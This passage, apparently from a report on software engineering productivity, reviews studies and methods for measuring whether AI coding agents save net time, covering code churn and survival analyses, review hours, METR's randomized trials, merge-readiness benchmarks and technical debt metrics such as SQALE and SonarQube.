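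Code from Codex and Devin had about the same churn as code written by people. Like any per-line measure, though, this one favours an agent that uses more lines for the same feature.

### Nine choices that affect the result

Other studies of agents' code have reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits keep all their lines more often than commits from any agent they studied, while Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon lines change. In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much of this disagreement could come from the methods.

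They began with all 854,139 lines that the 2,802 pull requests had added to the 215 repositories, and identified nine choices that any such study has to make:

- how to follow a line through later versions of a file
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- which edits count as a change
- how to classify the purpose of a change
- whether to compare code across repositories or only within them
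- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who made a change

The purpose of a change is relevant to the dispute over whether agents' code needs more bug fixes, and who made the change is relevant to how much maintenance people still do. The other measurement choices affect how long code appears to last. Rahman and colleagues combined several of these in 88 analyses, 44 for Devin and 44 for the supervised agents. They then varied how they calculated uncertainty and, mainly for Devin, the observation period.

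Devin's results changed the most. Unless marked otherwise in the table, these figures exclude copied and generated files and compare Devin's code with human code from all the repositories.

| Method | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
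| Each line, including copied and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Each line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each line, with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |
| Each line, compared only within repositories | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

The same code can therefore appear either to last slightly longer than human code or to need changing much sooner. Most of the variation in the first three rows comes from one pull request, in which Devin added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Developers later changed only 4.8% of those lines, which make up 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the data. When Devin's five largest pull requests are excluded, developers changed 37.5% of its lines.

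The pdfme contribution dominates the result when each line counts once, but has the same influence as a ten-line fix when each pull request counts once. Counting blocks gives still more weight to the many small pieces of code that Devin wrote. A block counts as changed as soon as anyone changes one of its lines.

All of these units are valid. Counting lines shows how much of the total text will last, while counting pull requests shows what happens to a typical contribution. The figure per pull request is the closer match for a net speedup per kept change.

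The row for eight months of follow-up differs because it covers a different sample of code, so it isn't evidence that Devin's code deteriorates with age. Requiring eight months excludes every pull request that merged too late to be followed that long, and those contained 61.7% of Devin's lines, including the pdfme contribution. When the researchers followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as at eight months.

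Copied and generated files cause an even larger distortion. Projects often store third-party libraries and automatically generated files alongside their own code. Replacing such a file changes thousands of lines at once, even though nobody rewrote them. In this sample, 96% of the lines that the original study had excluded for this reason came from human pull requests, most of them in one file. Including these files raises the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%.

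The results also depend on how a program tracks lines. The simplest method checks whether line 40, for example, still has the same content. If someone inserts a line at the top of the file, the old line 40 becomes line 41 and the program records a change. A more careful method follows the line itself when it moves or the file is renamed. Rahman and colleagues checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes recorded by line number were real, compared with 99% for the careful method. On the same sample, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.99 by line number and 1.29 by the careful method.

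An edit that alters a line's content may still be trivial, and 18.8% of such edits changed only whitespace. In one project, a commit to satisfy an automatic style check altered 128 of Devin's lines, and only 17 of those edits changed the structure of the code. Ignoring trivial edits changed the size of the differences between agents and people but did not reverse any of them.

### Why many lines can be little evidence

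The interval for Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 depends heavily on whether lines of code are treated as independent. If each of the 644,177 lines left after the exclusions were independent evidence, the interval would run from 0.882 to 0.910, and the study would have shown very precisely that Devin's code lasts longer.

The lines aren't independent, because one decision can change thousands of them. If a team replaces its payment system and deletes 5,000 lines in an afternoon, all those deletions reflect a single decision. Clustering the errors by repository accounts for this by treating lines in the same project as related. The interval then runs from 0.425 to 1.889, so the data are compatible with developers changing Devin's lines at anywhere from less than half the human rate to nearly twice that rate.

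What most of the Devin analyses appear to show depends entirely on whether they treat lines of code as independent or cluster errors by repository. Of the 22 analyses that compare code across repositories, 15 find that developers change Devin's code significantly sooner when lines are treated as independent, but only 3 do when errors are clustered. To test whether chance could explain those 3, the researchers shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. About a third of the shuffles produced at least 3 such results.

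The conclusion for the supervised agents is firmer. Of their 44 estimated hazard ratios, 42 are below 1, and 24 show significantly longer survival even with clustered errors, which is more than chance would readily explain. The only one that shows significantly shorter survival relies on the inaccurate tracking by line number. Most of the advantage comes from Copilot, whose hazard ratio within repositories is 0.65, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.95. This supports the earlier finding that such code is not disposable, but it provides little evidence about Cursor or Claude Code, which together contributed only 75 pull requests.

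### "No difference detected" does not mean "equal"

None of the 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code in the same repository found a significant difference. This does not show that Devin's code lasts as long, because only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code. Rahman and colleagues calculate that a comparison of this size would reliably detect a difference only if the hazard ratio were below 0.32 or above 3.13. If developers changed Devin's code at twice the human rate, the study would probably have missed the difference.

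The interval for the hazard ratio within repositories runs from 0.41 to 2.08. Developers changed 9.6% of human lines within 14 days, so if the ratio applied evenly over that period, the share for Devin could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. A speedup calculation should use the whole range rather than assume a ratio of 1 because the difference was not significant.

The comparison between agents in the 90-day study has a similar weakness. When Rahman and colleagues applied the study's measure of churn to their own data and allowed for differences between repositories, no agent differed significantly from people. Some agents had too few pull requests for this result to show that the agents are all alike.

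### Which tools the results describe

The survival results from Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, and the 90-day comparison, all describe agents as they were between December 2024 and July 2025. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026. GitClear's study of 623 million changes is about as recent, but it reports trends over time and doesn't compare agents' lines with human lines in the same projects.

Updating the older comparisons takes more than collecting more months of data. Between January and June 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 repositories, and 724 of its 780 pull requests went to one of them. Developers had meanwhile taken up other agents that handle whole tasks. Rahman and colleagues counted about 76,000 merged pull requests from Google's Jules and 11,000 from Kiro in those six months.

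Human code for comparison is also becoming harder to find. In a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests, an estimated 5.5% showed traces of AI that AIDev had missed, and this figure excludes AI help that left no trace. A share that small barely affects the 2025 results. But in a company where AI writes most of the code, there may be too little current human work to compare against, and the team may have to use its own code from before it adopted agents. It would then again be difficult to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the meantime.

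### A procedure for measuring churn

A team can avoid most of these problems by choosing its method before looking at the results. The steps below largely follow the recommendations in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*.

1. **Remove copied and generated files.** Exclude third-party libraries, build output and anything else that a program regenerates. Keep all the remaining lines. Taking only the first 100 lines of each file may seem harmless, but limits on files and lines moved Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.29, because they cut most from the largest pull requests.

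2. **Follow the line, not its number.** Git, the system that most projects use to store their history, has a command called "blame" that can trace lines forward in time and detect moves and copies. Check a sample of the recorded changes by hand, and report separately how many affected only spacing.

3. **Compare within the same repository.** Use AI-assisted and other code that merged over the same period. If the two kinds of work differ, for instance because agents write most of the tests, compare similar files or tasks.

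4. **Count lines and pull requests separately.** Give both results, along with the share of lines in the largest pull request. If the two results disagree, find out which contributions are responsible before choosing one for the speedup.

5. **Cluster the errors by repository.** State how many repositories contain both kinds of code and how small a difference the comparison could detect. A team with only one repository can group lines by pull request instead, but its result then applies only to that project. Individual projects can differ enormously. In one repository in the re-analysis, developers changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines, and in another they changed 73% and 1%.

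6. **State the window.** For two-week churn, include only code that is at least two weeks old. For a longer period, use survival analysis so that recent code still counts. Give the merge dates and the versions of the AI tools, and check whether a longer window changes which pull requests are in the sample.

A usable result might read as follows, with invented figures: "Within 14 days of merging, developers changed or deleted 9% of the lines in AI-assisted pull requests and 8% in other pull requests. Each pull request counts equally. The data cover 40 repositories from March to June 2026 and exclude generated files. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points lower to 4 points higher for AI-assisted pull requests."

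## Counting the hours spent on review, debugging and repair

A project's history doesn't record working hours, so a team needs other ways to find out how long its members spend reviewing code, debugging it and repairing it after the merge. Most studies cover only one of these stages, and some count comments or follow-up commits because nobody recorded the hours.

### Review before the merge

Chen and Stratton's study follows code from the first draft to the finished feature at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and contain about 300 million events, such as code submissions, completed tasks and calendar meetings.

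The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in companies that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in similar companies that had not. If adopters' output rose by 30% while the others' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of the tool would be 20 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if output in both groups would have changed by similar amounts without the tool. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the date of adoption depends on how long a company's security checks, legal approval and pilots take. A company that expects a busy year could still hurry those steps, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

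| Change after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant. For assistants, which suggest code while a person works, only the increase in commits was.

Completed work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that companies marked as resolved in Jira, a tool for tracking work, as well as completed projects and features. Neither count rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

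Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The number of pull requests also rose, so total review work may have grown a lot. If a team receives 23% more pull requests and each takes 20% longer to review (an invented figure), its review hours rise by 48%. However, GitHub, the website where many teams store and review code, records when people open, comment on and approve a pull request, but not how long they spend reading it. Part of the longer review time may therefore be waiting.

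The 12% limit applies to a company's total output, not to output per engineer. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. If a company kept its output steady with 13.8% fewer engineers, output per engineer would be 16% higher. The results also average over everyone in a company, including engineers who never used the agent.

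Xu and colleagues studied who does the work of review and revision. When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed the tool for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022. The projects in endorsed languages added 17.7% more lines and received 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison predicted. For the same number of pull requests, developers also added 2.4% more commits after submission, the study's measure of rework.

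This increase in rework doesn't necessarily mean that the code got worse. If lines rose by 17.7% and pull requests by 4.3%, the average pull request grew by about 13%, and longer pull requests normally need more revision whoever writes them. Follow-up commits per pull request rose by much less, so rework per line may have fallen. This calculation is rough because the study estimates each percentage separately from monthly totals.

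The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues estimate that each contributor in the most active quarter did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since each would have to take as much time as 16 commits. Perhaps every review became more demanding, or some of these contributors moved to work that the study didn't track. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, and at the time it only suggested code as a person typed. The study is evidence that hours can move from authors to reviewers, but it is weaker evidence of how many hours coding agents add to review today.

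### What a timed trial captures

A trial can measure people's time more directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) describes a trial that recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Difficult tasks were therefore equally likely to fall in either group, so a difference in average times would reflect either AI or chance.

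The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. This result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, used by developers who already knew their code very well.

The recorded time includes much of what a count of merged lines leaves out, such as writing instructions, checking the AI's output and debugging it. But it doesn't include the hours other people spend on review, or repairs long after the developer has finished. The result is therefore more complete than a gross speedup but less complete than a net one. The true figure would be worse than the trial's if AI made reviewing slower or later repairs more frequent, and could be better if AI led developers to write better tests.

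METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026. The speedups in the table are METR's percentages converted to the ratio of time without AI to time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
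| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both later intervals are consistent with no change. METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than these estimates, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and METR suspects that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour made this worse.

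A trial can understate the speedup from AI if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each. The speedup across all ten tasks is 100 hours divided by 69, or 1.45. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a speedup of 70 divided by 63, or 1.11. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the developer decides which tasks to withhold before the rest are randomized.

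Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest manual tasks, the remaining ones make manual work look faster than it is. Other developers told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, such as in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. In those cases, the trial compares the time taken to produce work of different quality.

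METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, trials that give everyone a fixed task, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it, although this last design could make people even less willing to join. More recently, it examined evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such access could reveal more about how researchers spend their time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

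### Passing tests and being fit to merge

The slowdown in METR's first trial surprised many experts because agents were already doing well on benchmarks. The best models of the time could solve about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to grade solutions to real software problems. But a change can pass its tests and still need a lot of work before a project's maintainers will accept it.

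METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, and none was ready to merge. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting errors.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of these pull requests, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes to write each change. An unacceptable pull request can therefore still save time. If the agent's attempt took no human time, starting from it would save 36 minutes on average. But the developer also has to write the instructions, wait for the result and understand the agent's solution, and these steps could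 take up all the time saved. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers had not written the original code.

In a larger review, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, to judge 296 pull requests from agents. The tasks came from three established open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and nearly all the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

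The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their own projects' earlier decisions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its solutions. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the original problem.

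The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human author would normally revise the code in response to comments. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' work easier to accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models.

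In the formula for a net speedup, the share of attempts kept should exclude only work that the team discards. This rejection rate can't be used directly to calculate that share, because many of the rejected pull requests needed revision. Suppose that writing and reviewing an AI-assisted change takes 5 hours, and that half the changes need one more hour of revision before the merge. A change then takes 5.5 hours on average, but dividing 5 by a 50% acceptance rate would give 10 hours.

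Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that a test from an existing pull request may be too strict, because its author wrote it to check one particular solution. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 failed solutions to 27 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers found a valid solution for only one of the problems. But people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so other benchmarks may reject more good code.

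Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a more recent benchmark meant to grade directly whether code is fit to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions leave some requirements for the agent to work out. For example, they may describe a bug in one part of the code that also exists in another, and a thorough agent would fix both. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

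| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |

These results date from late October 2026. The score includes partial credit, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found faults in the original. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools. Even so, the benchmark is useful evidence that strong models still leave work for reviewers when the instructions are incomplete, though it doesn't measure how many hours that work takes.

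### Repairs after the merge

Review does not catch every fault. Xia and Miller followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the later changes by purpose. Overall, developers changed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45).

Agents' and human code differed more in why it was later changed. The rate of corrective maintenance was 46% higher for agents' code (interval 2% to 108%), and bug fixes accounted for most of the difference. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. On a 400-line change, that would be about 16 lines for agents and 11 for humans.

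This finding depends on a program correctly identifying bug fixes. Xia and Miller's program searched commit messages for keywords and standard prefixes, and passed unclear cases to a language model. Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data. They also found no significant difference in how soon lines change, but their result for corrective maintenance depended on how they classified the commits.

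Searching messages for keywords can count other work as repair and miss actual repairs. "Fix spacing on the new payment page" may describe the last step of a new feature, while "Round refunds once" describes a repair without using any obvious keyword. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the later changes to agents' lines. If agents word their messages differently from people, these errors could affect agents' and people's code unequally, and so create a false difference between them or hide a real one.

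Rahman and colleagues compared both methods' labels with 618 assigned by hand. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two sets of labels agree no more often than chance and 1 if they agree completely. Language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about the same as two people labelling the same commits, while keyword rules scored only 0.38. Xia and Miller's mixture of rules and a language model scored 0.94 in their own check, but that check used only 100 commits and one person's labels.

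Xia and Miller may still be right despite the disagreement, because their data are more recent and Rahman and colleagues had relatively little code from some agents. But a team should not assume that its own AI-written code needs 46% more repairs. It would do better to try several values and see how much they affect the speedup.

In the earlier worked example, a manual change needed 2 hours of rework, and the speedup before upkeep was 1.30. Suppose that rework hours rise in proportion to corrective maintenance:

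| Corrective maintenance for AI-written code | Rework with AI | Speedup before upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for manual code | 2.0 hours | 1.45 |
| 46% higher | 2.9 hours | 1.31 |
| 108% higher | 4.2 hours | 1.15 |

AI still saves time in every row. However, these rates are per line. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same feature, a 46% higher rate means 4.4 hours of rework, and the speedup falls to 1.13. The calculation also assumes that each corrected line takes equally long to fix in both kinds of code. Finding a fault may take longer if nobody on the team understands the AI-written version.

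Xia and Miller also looked for project features that might explain why agents' code lasted much better in some projects than in others, and found a link with the share of pull requests merged without review. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the rate at which developers changed agents' lines, relative to the rate for human lines, was about 6% higher. These rates include all changes, not only repairs.

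Skipping review could well cause some of the difference, since a reviewer can catch mistakes before they enter the project. But projects that skip review may also be younger or more experimental, and their developers may rewrite code more often for other reasons. All the project features in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The result justifies testing whether more review would save a team time later, but it doesn't show that every hour of review saves at least as much time as it takes.

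The hours spent on repair also depend on who does it. Xia and Miller found that people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines, and agents made the rest. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies with differing results. In one, agents made most of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests. In the other, people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI had created. Even a fix that an agent writes can take human time, because somebody may have noticed the fault, described it and checked the repair.

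### Ways of recording the hours

A team can get its own figures from logs, from surveys, or by asking people at random moments what they are doing. Each method has its own bias, so it helps to use at least two.

**Logs** automatically record activity and can show when a developer sent an instruction to an agent, opened a pull request or commented on one. They cover every working day and do not rely on memory. But they miss work that leaves no trace, such as reading code or discussing a fault with a colleague. A total based only on logs will probably be too low for review and debugging, which involve a lot of reading.

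The total can also be too high if the analyst counts all the time between the first and last event as human work. An agent may run for two hours while the developer has lunch, and a pull request may wait all weekend for a reviewer. If a developer supervises three agents at once, the analyst should count the overlapping time only once, as in the transcript analysis described earlier.

In **time sampling**, people report what they are doing at random moments. A program might offer a choice between writing new code, reviewing, debugging unmerged code, repairing merged code and everything else. Suppose 20 developers answer four times a day for 25 working days, giving 2,000 answers. If 300 of them are "repairing merged code", the team spends about 15% of its time on those repairs, or 24 hours per developer in a 160-hour month.

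This method captures reading and thinking, and people don't have to remember how long anything took. Its main bias comes from unanswered questions. A developer who is concentrating on a difficult bug may ignore the prompt, so the sample would contain too little debugging. One person's answers on the same day also tend to be alike, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers would. Someone who reviews code while an agent works in the background should report the review, since it has their attention.

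**Surveys** are cheap and can cover work that no tool records, but people find it hard to judge how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the gap probably comes from tasks, mentioned earlier, that nobody would have done by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project.

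Even the lower answers may be too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial in which developers had misjudged their speed.

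Companies' internal surveys can have the same problems. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey of employees' AI use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the granularity of its questions.

To estimate a net speedup, it is probably better to ask people how many hours they worked than how many they think they saved. People can answer "How many hours did you spend last week repairing code that the team had already merged?" from memory, but "How long would this have taken without AI?" requires them to imagine something that never happened. Memory is also unreliable. People may forget ten short interruptions and remember one terrible afternoon, so a team could compare the answers with a few weeks of time sampling.

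To tell whether AI-written code takes more hours to fix, the team also needs to know which earlier change caused each repair. When developers close a bug, they can record the hours they spent on it and use the project history to identify and record the pull request that introduced it. They may blame an agent more readily than a colleague or themselves. To reduce that bias, someone who doesn't know which pull requests used AI could check a sample of the recorded causes.

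## How technical debt was measured before AI assistants

Long before AI assistants existed, software engineers were trying to measure how much extra time new features take in badly designed code. A team that records only its repair hours misses this extra time. Engineers disagreed about which code counts as debt, so their figures don't all cover the same thing.

### From incomplete understanding to any poor code

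The debt metaphor began as a defence of rewriting code. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a program for managing short-term investments that a small team built up from a prototype. Cunningham wrote that early code may satisfy customers, but too much of it makes a program impossible for its developers to master. He compared shipping such code to going into debt, which speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt".

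Cunningham used the debt metaphor for code that reflects an outdated understanding of a problem, not for careless code. A team learns how to think about a problem partly by releasing software and seeing how it works out, so its older code no longer matches what it understands. This mismatch keeps hindering developers until they reorganise the program. In a 2009 video transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham says he was "never in favor of writing code poorly", because a team can repay the debt only if the code is clean enough to reorganise.

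By 2009, many programmers used "technical debt" for any poor code. The programmer Robert Martin wanted to reserve the term for deliberate decisions that bring a short-term benefit. InfoQ's *Dissecting Technical Debt* (2009) quotes his view that "a mess is always a loss". Fowler replied in *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009) that the metaphor is useful for messy code too, because a mess slows later work.

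Fowler classified technical debt by whether the team took it on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent. A team takes on deliberate, prudent debt when it ships a simple design to meet a release date after weighing the extra work this will cause later. If the developers know how to design well but wrongly believe they have no time for it, the debt is deliberate and reckless. Developers who know nothing about good design take on reckless debt inadvertently. Even an excellent team takes on some inadvertent debt, because it may have to work on a project for a year before it learns what the design should have been.

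A team can record deliberate debt when it takes it on, but it discovers inadvertent debt only later, often when a change turns out to be harder than expected. Good developers accumulate debt too, so a fair estimate of the speedup from AI has to include some of the extra work that debt later causes in code written by hand.

### Repair time from coding rules

The SQALE method (Software Quality Assessment Based on Lifecycle Expectations) converts broken coding rules into hours of repair. In *Managing Technical Debt with the SQALE Method*, Letouzey and Ilkiewicz (2012) describe how a team lists the rules that define "right code" and gives each rule a formula for the time needed to fix a violation. Correcting bad indentation takes moments, while removing duplicated code may require restructuring and new tests. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, then counts the violations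 and adds up the repair times. In an example from a later article of the same title (Letouzey, 2016), a team rushing to meet a deadline breaks 15 rules and so "borrows" 3 hours and 20 minutes.

SonarQube, a popular tool of this kind, has a rule against functions with too many possible paths through them. According to *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020), the tool allows 5 minutes to fix each violation, plus 1 minute for every point of complexity above a threshold. If the online shop's special cases for dollars push one function in each of the eleven files 7 points over the threshold, each function needs 12 minutes of work, and the debt comes to 2 hours and 12 minutes.

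In the original example, replacing the special cases with a table of currencies would take about ten hours. The tool finds eleven complicated functions but has no rule for a missing table, so its estimate is far too low.

The total can also be too high. Suppose the shop has an old reporting module with 180 minor violations, each estimated to take 5 minutes to fix. They add 15 hours to the debt even if nobody opens the module again. Letouzey accepts that a poor score is no cause for worry if an application has little business value and needs little maintenance. The total may also include small repairs to code that the team would replace anyway while fixing a larger structural problem.

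Even for repairs that developers do make, the estimated times tend to be too long. In *On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time* (2020), Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues had 81 junior developers fix violations in 21 open-source Java projects and found that SonarQube had overestimated the time in most cases. In *How long do Junior Developers take to Remove Technical Debt Items?* (2020), Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues found that junior developers never needed more than half the time SonarQube estimated. Both studies tested only faults that SonarQube can detect, so they don't show that it overestimates the time needed to fix a bad design.

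It is also unclear how much trouble unfixed violations cause. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) reports a weak relationship between violations and later problems.

SonarQube's debt ratio can also mislead in comparisons of AI-written and manual code, because it makes longer code look healthier even when the debt is the same. The ratio is the repair time divided by the estimated time to write the code, which SonarQube assumes is 30 minutes per line. For the 400-line dollar change, that estimate is 200 hours, although the developer would have needed about twelve. With 2.2 hours of repairs, the ratio is 1.1%. If an agent had used 800 lines for the same feature, with the same eleven violations, the ratio would be about 0.55%.

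SQALE includes an estimate of interest, which it calls the non-remediation cost. It covers the extra maintenance, bugs and lost income that a violation causes. Letouzey and Ilkiewicz concede that these effects are difficult to model, and suggest giving each class of violation, such as "critical" or "major", a symbolic penalty. The penalties help a team decide what to fix first, but they aren't measured in hours, so they don't belong in a speedup calculation.

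### Time that developers report losing

Another approach is to ask developers how much time they lose to technical debt. *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) surveyed 43 developers from six companies twice a week for seven weeks in late 2016. Each time, the developers estimated the share of their working time they had wasted because of technical debt since the previous survey. Across 473 reports, the mean was 23.1% and the median 17.1%. The most common loss was below 10%, but six developers reported losing more than half their time.

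A team of ten that works 400 hours a week and loses 23% of them to technical debt loses 92 hours. Without the debt, the same work would take 308 hours, so the debt makes it take about 1.3 times as long. With the median loss, the factor would be about 1.2.

Estimates of the time lost to technical debt depend on how researchers ask. An earlier survey asked 258 software practitioners for a single estimate, and the average was 36%. Having to recall a long period may have inflated that figure, although the respondents also had a wider range of jobs than the developers in later studies. Besker and colleagues then repeated their study with 47 developers at a German company and got 28.5%. This time they asked only about one major task each week, which took up an average of 58% of the developers' time, so the result may not apply to the rest of their work.

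Frequent surveys require developers to remember less, but they still have to estimate how long the work would have taken in better code. Although Besker and colleagues gave participants material explaining technical debt, one developer might blame a slow afternoon on bad design while another blames a difficult problem.

The 23% also includes time spent reducing the principal, because developers could select refactoring as an activity on which they had wasted time, and some refactoring removes debt. If that refactoring accounted for 5 of the 23 percentage points (an invented figure), interest would be 18% of working time.

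The 23% loss comes from all the debt in a team's projects, including debt that is many years old, so it should not all be attributed to code merged last month. A team could ask the same question before and after adopting AI. If the answer rose from 23% to 30%, the time left for other work would fall by about 9%. The team would still need to check whether something else had changed, such as the age of its software or the kind of features it was building.

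### Defects and delays in files with known problems

A third approach is to grade the quality of files and then track their defects and development time. *Code Red* (Tornhill, 2022) graded 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases with a tool from CodeScene, Tornhill's own company. Low-quality files had 15 times as many defects as high-quality ones. Resolving an issue, such as a bug report or a feature request, took 124% more development time on average in low-quality files, and the longest delays were nine times as long.

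If an issue takes 10 hours in a good file, it would take 22.4 hours in a bad one at that rate. A team that resolves 20 such issues a year in its bad files would spend 248 extra hours on them, which is the interest on its technical debt. For assessing a speedup, this measure is more suitable than an estimate of repair time because it is based on work that developers did.

But difficult problems can cause both messy code and slow work. The shop's tax calculations have to follow many countries' rules, while its opening hours page does very little. Suppose the tax file gets a poor grade and its issues take 22.4 hours each. If they would take 18 hours even in a well-designed file, the interest is only 4.4 hours per issue, or 88 hours a year. Comparing similar changes to the same file before and after a redesign would remove some of this bias.

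*Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, covered 79 commercial software projects. Developers generally worked faster in better code, but the files with the worst grades were not the slowest to work in. A team therefore can't assume that every drop in a quality score adds a fixed number of hours.

Churn can identify troublesome code without any grading. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) examined changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, covering 2,465 program files built from about 45 million lines of code. Absolute measures of churn, such as the number of changed lines, explained only 5% of the variation in defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines. Eight relative measures, such as changed lines as a share of all lines, explained 81%. When the researchers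 fitted their model to two thirds of the program files and used it to rank the rest by defect density, the ranking was close to the actual one (a correlation of 0.93).

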